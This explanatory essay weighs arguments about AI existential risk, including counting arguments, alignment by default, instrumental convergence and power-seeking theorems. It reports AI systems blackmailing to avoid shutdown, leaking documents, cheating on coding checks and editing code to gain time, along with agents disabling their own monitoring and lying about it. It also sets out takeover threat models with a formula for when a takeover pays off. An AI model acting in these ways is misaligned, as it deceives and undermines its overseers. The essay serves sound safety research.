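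According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is relying on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the line. It is one third if we join two random points on the edge, one half if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if we pick a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line. Each method treats its possibilities equally, so "random" has no definite meaning until we pick one. Similarly, the share of "possible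 goals" that are good for humans depends on how we list the goals.

One reader replied that almost any sensible way of listing possible goals would give friendly ones a tiny share, unless somebody built a preference for friendliness into the list. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution favoured them. Nobody knows how hard it is to train AI systems in a way that favours leaving humans alive as strongly as evolution favoured legs.

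The two disagreed less than this suggests. The reader illustrated his reasoning with made-up numbers. A randomly chosen superintelligent network would have almost no chance of being friendly. Training it on human text might raise the chance to about 20 percent, and further training to about 50. On this view, the counting argument is a starting point, but nearly all of the final estimate comes from evidence about training. The post's author agreed that counting provides some evidence, though weaker evidence the less it reflects how developers actually train their systems.

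Belrose and Pope go much further, putting the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify a figure that low, so they also need reasons to think scheming is unlikely. One is that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when a subtle cue shows that it can get away with misbehaving. This is a reason to think scheming less likely, but hardly enough to rule it out with 99.9 percent confidence. The figure also covers only scheming, and a system could have bad goals without hiding them.

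### Many goals can produce the same behaviour

A better version of the counting argument starts from the fact that developers reward what a system does, while several different motives could lead it to do the same thing. This version doesn't assume a random draw. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint your barn red. It may end up caring about red barns, but it may instead like bright colours, smooth arm movements or your approving looks. They think it will most likely have a mixture of such preferences. All of these lead to a red barn during training, but they could lead to very different things once the system is much more intelligent and has many more options.

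Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce. People have many of the desires that helped their ancestors have children, but most don't want as many children as possible. When sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of genetic offspring, few people were interested. Yudkowsky and Soares also asked people online whether they would pay one dollar to have one of their chromosomes placed in each of a million children born next year, which is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, about 49 percent declined. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

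A video game experiment shows how a trained system can learn the wrong goal, and how more varied training might prevent this. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes how Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right, and it kept doing so when they moved the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to fix this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new games, but the system learned the intended one.

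But the game-playing system knew nothing about its own training. Another commenter pointed out that a system with that knowledge could do well in training whatever its goal was. A system whose only goal was to make everything black would have a reason to fetch coins while its developers were watching, so that they didn't change its goal. More varied training games would not expose it. He conceded that such deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and what it is pretending is true. This makes deceptive systems somewhat less likely, but he thought the effect might be very small. The coin experiment is therefore good evidence about systems that don't understand that they are in training, but weaker evidence about those that do.

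Belrose and Pope reject the question of which goal is "really" behind a system's behaviour. In their view, a goal is just a convenient way to describe patterns in what a system does, so a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has good goals in every sense that matters. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for operations and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect a more powerful version to find plans that its scoring system happened to rate highly, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, as one might fear.

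This is a reasonable account of what goals are, but it doesn't remove the problem. Developers still need to know how a system will behave in situations unlike those in training, and Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns will become more influential in such situations. Their hospital program fails its patients even though it doesn't plot against anybody.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that language models trained on identical examples of good behaviour can adopt different values. Before that training, the researchers trained each model on documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how a model should behave, and the values it later adopted depended on which spec it had read about. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that good behaviour in training doesn't determine a system's values. But it also means developers can influence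 which values a system learns from its examples, and the researchers used this method to reduce misbehaviour substantially.

### Alignment by default

Some people think that present methods will probably produce safe systems without any breakthrough, an outcome known as alignment by default. Bentham's Bulldog defended this view in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and put the probability of that outcome at about 70 percent. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment at MIRI, quoted and answered the review at length in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

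The case for alignment by default relies on methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people rate highly. Bentham's Bulldog argues that training a system on human text and then rewarding the behaviour people like naturally produces a system people like, and he thinks existing models confirm this. Even if training left some flaws, he argues, it would select very strongly against anything like trying to kill people. He adds that if these methods naturally produced murderous systems, today's models should already be considering a takeover in the reasoning they write out before answering, and they aren't.

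He also thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution could not foresee birth control, but developers can anticipate what a system may face and train it for many situations. Evolution also rewarded organisms for reproducing, whether or not they cared about it. If it had favoured those that explicitly valued having descendants, people would probably value that now. Developers can check what a system seems to care about and keep adjusting it, much as a breeder selects dogs for their temperament.

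Harms agrees that human foresight is an important advantage, but doubts that developers will have enough. He imagines a person whose mind is copied into a computer, and who then edits it to be endlessly enthusiastic about accounting. Practically nothing in a language model's training concerns how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared humans for condoms. A powerful AI might invent many technologies that its developers never thought of.

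He also objects that people's approval is a poor guide to what is good. If slaveholders had trained an AI on their own ratings, it would have learned to defend slavery. Training on approval also rewards a system for saying what users want to hear, even when it is false. Harms denies that existing models are reliably nice, citing several that flattered users or turned hostile. When he raised this with Bentham's Bulldog, Bentham's Bulldog replied that it was more accurate to say the models "weren't agentic", meaning that they did little on their own initiative, than to call them nice. That concession weakens the argument from current behaviour, since the future systems people worry about will act on their own far more.

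On selection against murder, Harms replied that developers can punish only behaviour that occurs in training, and he doubted that they had given models many chances to seize power there. A model that recognises such a scenario as a test might also learn only how to pass tests. He added that good generalisation could be dangerous too. Models usually do worse at any task when they run out of time or computing power, and a model that learns a general lesson from this may come to want resources and power for their own sake. He did not expect a model to think about taking over the world in training, where that would achieve nothing, but he did expect smaller signs and thought they had appeared. For example, a research system called the AI Scientist changed its own program to give itself more time.

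Harms gives good reasons to doubt that training on approval produces exactly the right values, but doesn't show that the wrong ones would be deadly. A system that flatters people too much is flawed, but it may have no wish to harm them. Bentham's Bulldog has shown that present methods produce mostly acceptable behaviour in familiar situations. He hasn't shown what happens in unfamiliar ones. His 70 percent figure is a judgement about how to weigh these considerations, and no experiment has tested it.

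### How close do an AI's values have to be?

Training might produce values that are close to human ones but not identical. Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by nearly the right values could still be worthless. The book's online page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* repeats his best-known example, in which a superintelligence shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It might find the best possible day and make everyone repeat it forever.

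In her AI Impacts post, Katja Grace doubts that value is fragile in the way this argument needs. She says the example of leaving out boredom shows only that removing a whole component of human values would be disastrous, while a system that learns from large amounts of data is more likely to get every component slightly wrong. She compares this to producing pictures of faces. A face with no nose hardly looks human, and a child drawing from memory might forget the nose. But programs that learn from photographs almost never leave it out, and nearly all the faces they generate look normal. She thinks people make mistakes like leaving out boredom when they try to write down human values from memory, which seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009 than it does now.

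Small errors may also be harmless because human values already vary. People would probably disagree about what is good even after unlimited reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within this human range would be no worse in expectation than leaving it to some other person. Society can also live with a wider range of values that are not quite human, since laws and incentives keep even rather nasty people from doing much harm. Grace expects this wider range to be smaller for very capable systems. She concludes that a pessimist has to show that AI will fall outside the acceptable range, not just that it will be imperfectly aligned, and nobody knows how large that range is.

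Yudkowsky and Soares reply that closeness to human values can't be measured on a single scale. A model that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time might have motives quite different from niceness that usually lead to nice behaviour. Even real concern for humans could go wrong. A system might want "free people getting what they want" and grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Another might preserve humans but edit them to suit its other preferences, as people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. They argue that people will flourish only if a superintelligence cares about exactly that. They accept that an AI with every human value except novelty is an unrealistic example, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost certainly avoid that mistake too.

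The disagreement depends partly on how strongly a system optimizes for its values. A program that generates typical faces copies what it has seen, but one that searched for the image with the highest possible "face score" might produce something no human would recognise, just as the hospital program arrived at endless cleaning. Grace's analogy therefore works well for systems that imitate people, but less well for systems that look for the most extreme way to satisfy what they have learned.

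*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a middle position based on this difference. It agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that slightly wrong values would be dangerous in a system that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but argues that people don't need to build such systems. Other kinds could be safe even with rather alien motives. This matters most for systems of intermediate ability, which people might use to help make later ones safe. On this view, alignment looks easier, provided developers can resist building relentless optimisers.

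### Evidence from current models

Experiments on language models can at least show how far training on one task changes behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer-security class, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it. The model seems to have learned something broader about what kind of assistant it was.

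This result shows that narrow training can damage a model's behaviour in ways its developers didn't intend, but the researchers chose bad examples on purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training does the same. The result also fits poorly with the simple counting argument, because the model became bad in a way familiar from human stories rather than acquiring a random goal, such as counting grains of sand. This is what one would expect if the model's possible characters came from human writing.

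Good behaviour can spread in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct a serious fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

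| Further training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens (pieces of text) of examples in which an AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of such examples with explanations | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

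Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on situations like the tests, even though the advice examples resembled the tests much less. In those examples, the AI only talks to a person who faces a dilemma, whereas in the tests the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why, and when they skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent.

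They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In a separate experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't written to resemble the test. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the original fault came from gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversation, and that in unfamiliar situations models fell back on what they had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

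These findings support both Bentham's Bulldog's claim that training on good behaviour can carry over to quite different situations and Harms's claim that it can also teach a model to pass a particular test. Direct training on test-like situations reduced misbehaviour in those situations but didn't improve the models' scores in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had a blackmail rate near zero after such training, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have trusted Sonnet 4.5 too much.

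Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing a model the desired behaviour is often not enough, and that teaching it the reasons as well seems to work best. They found methods that generalised well only after trying others that didn't, so developers have to test whether good behaviour carries over to new situations rather than assume it will.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such tests can reveal what a superintelligence would want. On the page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they collect examples of odd behaviour, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the checks expected. They think these examples fit their theory that models have strange drives which usually coincide with helpfulness. But they caution that language models are "noisy sources of evidence", because developers train them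 to sound friendly, and that lessons from them may not apply to later systems built in other ways. If so, their own examples are also weak evidence that superintelligence won't be friendly.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low. A low risk today is only weak evidence about the goals of more capable systems, because a model can be safe simply by being too weak to do much damage. Harms thinks this weakness is the main reason existing models look friendly.

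Tests also become less informative once models can recognise them. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it. Later models may have, and a good score from one of them might show only that it recognised the test. An honest model might also recognise a test and behave just as it would anywhere else, so recognition alone doesn't prove that a model is hiding bad goals. To tell an honest model from one that is hiding bad goals, evaluators would have to compare how it behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't.

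## Why would an AI with different goals do harm?

The three-step argument is incomplete without a reason to expect that an AI system with different goals will harm people. A system whose goals have nothing to do with people, such as calculating the digits of pi, might leave them alone. Defenders usually reply that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and more control, and that people are an obstacle to getting both. The strength of this reply depends on how single-mindedly the system pursues its goals, and on what it would gain and risk by taking control.

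### How single-minded would the system be?

A system is goal-directed if it systematically acts to make some outcomes more likely than others. In her AI Impacts post, Katja Grace describes a range of such systems, starting with a thermostat. A slightly better system might also open and close the windows. A far more capable one might rebuild the house, pay for research and run a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. The range ends with a utility maximiser, which scores every outcome on a single scale and always takes the action with the highest expected score.

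A maximiser can come into conflict with people even when their aims look compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take energy from the other. A maximiser likewise has an interest in anything that gives it influence over the outcome it wants.

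No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations would take too long, and people only roughly approximate one. Grace thinks many useful systems could be much further from the ideal than people are, and calls them "weak pseudo-agents". One might consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't search for new ways to get a tidy house or redesign itself to want one more consistently. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 page written mainly by Grace, gives horses as an example. Horses have their own aims but aren't zealous about them, and they are probably worth more to their owners than horses that zealously optimised for something.

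Grace accepts that there is commercial demand for goal-directed systems, but she also sees an incentive to limit how goal-directed they are. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal tends to cause disasters, it should also cause many smaller unwelcome surprises, and customers will avoid it. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. She expects companies to stop making systems more goal-directed when the side effects would harm the user too much. That is still more goal-directedness than would be best for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people.

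A system might also become more like a maximiser by correcting its own inconsistencies. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. A trader could repeatedly take money from the system by leading it through this circle of swaps, so the system has a reason to change its preferences. Grace points out that the change may not help, because if the system decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences still form a circle. Such systems face some pressure to become consistent, but nobody has measured how quickly that pressure would turn a weak goal-seeker into a maximiser.

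### Instrumental convergence

The usual explanation of why different goals lead to harm is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2008 and Bostrom (2012) developed. It has four steps:

1. An agent has a final goal and chooses actions by how well they serve it.
2. Some things help with almost any final goal. The agent can usually do more for its goal if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, if it becomes more intelligent, and if it has better technology and more resources.
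3. Agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to seek these same things.
4. Resources are limited, and people both use them and can switch the agent off. A capable enough agent may serve its goal better by taking resources from people or by stopping them from interfering.

Good behaviour can be a means to an end in the same way. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin quotes Bostrom's example of an agent whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi. The agent may cooperate with people as long as cooperation produces the most digits. Bostrom wrote that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

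The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that people who fear a hostile AI are projecting human psychology onto machines. Humans and many other social animals compete for dominance because winning helped their ancestors have more offspring. They argue that the wish to dominate is separate from intelligence, so a machine could be very intelligent without it, and developers have no reason to add it.

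Critics are right that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. This follows from the argument's own second premise, since if intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, it doesn't guarantee ambition either. But instrumental convergence doesn't assume such a wish. An older Skeptic magazine article that argues for concern about AI supposes that machines will probably lack a lust for power, and will also lack empathy and fairness. It predicts conflict because ambitious goals require scarce resources. A company that drains a lake to water its crops needn't have anything against the fish. The objection is still right that an agent needs a goal for which control over people is actually useful, and it is not obvious how many goals are like that.

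### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. As a small example of the idea, suppose a robot stands at a fork. Turning left switches it off forever, while turning right lets it settle permanently in any one of three rooms. The robot cares only about which of these four end states it reaches, and each gives it a fixed reward.

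Suppose we know nothing about these rewards, so we draw all four independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. One of the three rooms is the best state three times in four, so the robot turns right three times in four, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on. With 99 rooms, it would turn right 99 times in 100.

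The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to the switched-off state in 6 of these and to one of the rooms in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that among all the ways to assign any given set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour it as oppose it.

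They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average from its present position:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The agent's current state is s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values future reward. V* is the most reward it could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the robot can reach all three rooms and stay in any of them, its position has a power of about 3/4 when γ is close to 1, the average of the highest of three draws.

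Turner and colleagues proved that an agent tends to have more power in positions with more options, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

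The results depend on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally for its reward function.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. In the robot's case, we can swap the label "off" with the label of any room.
- Every reshuffling of the rewards counts equally, however unlikely developers are to choose it.
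- The main result about avoiding shutdown is for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so that rewards along the way don't matter.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that real systems rarely see everything relevant and that even superhuman ones are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also note that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They conjecture, but did not prove, that agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

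The theorem is not true by definition, because an option can bring more power and still be the wrong choice for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. Power is an average across goals, so a move that is much better for a few goals and slightly worse for all the others can lead to more power.

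### What the critics say is missing

It is a long way from a robot that avoids an off switch to a machine that overthrows humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

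Thorstad grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money and influence, few will do serious harm to get more, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Catastrophe requires an AI that would try to rule the world, and he thinks most arguments support only the claim that an AI would seek some money and influence.

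He has three objections to using the theorem to support the third claim. One is that the theorem mainly concerns agents avoiding shutdown. That would explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try in the first place.

His next objection is that the problem looks too easy to fix. Suppose developers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can do things like count sheep there but can never leave. If we give the robot ten such states and keep the three rooms, the best state is in Dreamland ten times in thirteen. By the theorem's logic, most agents would go there and stay. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much the same and value them alike. But if so, the number of states behind each choice is a poor guide to what the agent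 will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown, because it relied on counting states.

Thorstad also objects that reshuffling an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most reshufflings of those preferences would rank a crime first, and adding more possible crimes would raise that proportion without making him any more likely to commit one. As in Belrose and Pope's objection to counting goals, how likely an agent is to do harm depends on the process that produced its values.

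Thorstad is too quick to trust that process. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can understand what people would object to, which makes the crudest misunderstandings less likely. But what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it does when carrying out a task.

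In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how Sia, an ideally rational agent with completely random desires, would choose. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even for a choice between survival and destruction, because she may care about anything that differs between the two outcomes. With more than two acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The effect can be small. In one example, the chances of choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

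When a choice leads to further choices, Gallow finds that Sia also tends to preserve her desires and to choose acts that give her more choices later. The robot at the fork fits the second tendency, since turning right lets it pick a room. But he finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she would then decide. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

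Gallow adds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he values the time it would take to become one more than the money. If Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the delivery.

Gallow's results depend heavily on what he means by random desires. In an online discussion of a draft, he said that the assumption to challenge was how he spreads probability over them. He assumes that knowing how much Sia likes one possible world doesn't help predict how much she likes any other. Most goals that people can describe are more orderly. An agent that wants paperclips prefers worlds with more of them, and it values a world with a million almost as much as a world with a million and one. Resources help with such goals much more often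 than with random desires. Gallow has shown that rationality alone doesn't make agents seek resources, but a trained system's goals are likely to be more orderly than Sia's.

Sharadin makes a different objection, that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. In his example, Brett is more likely to get whatever he wants by eating people than by eating poison, but this matters only if those are his only options. Similarly, acquiring extreme amounts of resources serves nearly any goal better than acquiring none, but agents will seldom have only those two options. They can usually acquire a moderate amount instead, which serves many goals just as well. For example, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar for buying a stick of gum.

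### Tarsney's reply

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) replies to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. Tarsney agrees with much of what they say but thinks there is some truth in the claim that agents converge on power. He describes an agent's position by the set of "lotteries" it can choose from, which are assignments of probabilities to the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If its set extends the other's in every direction, as more money or computing power might allow, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

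Staying in operation usually fits the first description. An agent that survives can do nothing, with roughly the same result as being destroyed, or it can do something else. Free information fits too, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. But Tarsney accepts that real choices are rarely this simple, since most open some possibilities and close others.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It prefers A, where it can rule out the outcome it dislikes and expect a value of 1, compared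 with 5/6 in B. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It prefers B, where it can make the outcome it likes more probable and expect a value of 1/2, compared with 1/3 in A. Which position agents tend to choose therefore depends on what kind of goals they have.

This problem largely disappears when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for achieving any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict if AI systems have a good chance of nearly complete control, and much harder to predict if they operate among many rivals, where seeking power carries risks and drawbacks. Whether instrumental convergence matters therefore depends partly on whether a system could override human control.

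An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so eager to please that anyone who suggested a topping would get it. In his sense, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is the situation people who worry about AI have in mind.

None of these writers claims to show that AI is safe. Gallow and Thorstad conclude that an argument for catastrophe needs assumptions about AI systems' goals and how developers build them, in addition to instrumental rationality. Tarsney defends only one premise of the case for catastrophe, and he is unsure how much weight the whole case deserves.

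### Would taking over be worth it?

A simple calculation shows what an agent's goals have to be like. Let C be how well the agent expects to achieve its goal if it cooperates, S how well it would do after a successful takeover, and F how well it would do after a failed one. If p is the chance of success and the agent cares about nothing else, a takeover is worth attempting when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > C, or equivalently p > (C − F)/(S − F).

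The table applies this to three agents with invented values. Each gets 1 if a takeover succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Agent | Value of cooperating | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has a modest goal, and people leave it alone | 0.99 | More than 99% |
| Has the same goal, but people are about to switch it off | 0.10 | More than 10% |
| Wants as many paperclips as possible | 0.001 | More than 0.1% |

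An agent with a modest goal has little to gain from a takeover and much to lose. A short-term goal makes a takeover even less attractive. If an agent cares only about finishing a report by this evening, controlling the world next year is of no use to it. The paperclip maker is dangerous because cooperation gives it almost nothing compared with what it could get by taking over. Any concern for people would make a takeover less attractive to all three agents, because they would then weigh the harm to people against what they would gain.

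Even modest goals are not automatically safe. The Skeptic article gives the example of a machine whose only task is to put one strawberry on a plate. If the machine maximises its chance of success, it can never be completely certain that the strawberry is there, so it could always raise the probability slightly, for instance by seizing the world's computers to check for ways it might be wrong. The same problem arises in Sharadin's stick of gum example if the agent cares about the difference between a 99.9 and a 99.99 percent chance of success. The obvious remedy is to build a system that stops when the result is good enough, but the Skeptic article warns that such a system might still create a maximiser if that were an easy way to reach the required standard.

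These dangers are real for a maximiser with no other concerns and an easy, reliable way to take over. If seizing the world's computers carried a serious risk of failure, trying it would make the strawberry less likely to reach the plate. The agents most likely to attempt a takeover are therefore those with large, long-term goals that cooperation would do little to advance. Agents with smaller goals are more likely to cause smaller harms, especially when someone threatens to stop them. These smaller harms are the kind that researchers have been able to observe.

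### What AI systems have done so far

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers. It placed each model in a fictional company and gave it a harmless business goal. In some tests, the company planned to replace the model or moved in a direction that conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted against the company, for example by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. Some did so after acknowledging in their reasoning that it was wrong. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could not have revealed this behavior, because it tested only what a model says when asked.

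Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, since a model that has been replaced can't pursue its goal. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few harmless ways to achieve their goals, and the models may have treated the situation as a story and played the part they thought it called for. The retraining experiments by Kutasov and colleagues also show that having a goal doesn't inevitably lead to such behaviour. Even the worst behaviour was an attempt to prevent one decision, and no model tried to gain control of anything beyond the company.

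*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases from 2026 in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that their environment was simulated, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the cases.

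These cases are evidence of recklessness. The models pursued a task somebody else gave them without giving enough weight to the possibility that real people would suffer. A system can be reckless in this way without wanting power, or even having a goal of its own. A system that wants power, even just as a means to something else, has a reason to keep control after the task is over, to resist correction and to hide what it is doing. A system that is only reckless has no such reason, so people can usually discover the damage and stop it. But if it is powerful enough, it could do irreversible harm before anyone notices.

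Some of OpenAI's cases are harder to classify. By mid-October 2026, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A few days later it described two more, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). In both, an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent removes whatever seems to block its task, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

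Two cases can't settle whether agents that weaken monitoring and lie about it want to escape human control, because a system trained to finish tasks and please its users might do both without any larger plan. A better test would be whether agents also weaken monitoring that doesn't interfere with their task, and whether they use the freedom they gain for anything else. If they do both, they are treating freedom from oversight as worth having, as instrumental convergence predicts, whereas if they do neither, the problem is probably recklessness.

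## Does a long chain of steps make catastrophe improbable?

The three-step argument needs several further steps before it supports a high probability of catastrophe, and any of them may fail. Zoellner made this a general objection in the comments under *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. He disputed each claim in a commenter's detailed argument about how competition might lead people to use AI dangerously. He added that even if he were convinced that ten such claims were each 75 percent likely, they would still "add up to nothing". Multiplying ten probabilities of 75 percent gives about 5.6 percent. He thinks every added claim is another chance to be wrong, so he asks for arguments of only a sentence or two.

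Other readers replied that the length of an argument is a poor guide to how many claims it depends on. Many sentences in a long argument only explain terms or clarify which claim the writer means. A short argument may also depend on claims it doesn't state, as the three-step argument does, and those claims can still be false.

The figure of 5.6 percent is also the probability that all ten claims are true. If the claims together guarantee the conclusion, the conclusion is at least that likely, and it may be more likely because it could be true even if some of the claims are false. For example, an engineer's ten-step explanation of why a bridge will collapse may contain a mistake, and the bridge may still collapse for another reason.

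### How to multiply probabilities

The rule for combining steps is the chain rule. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

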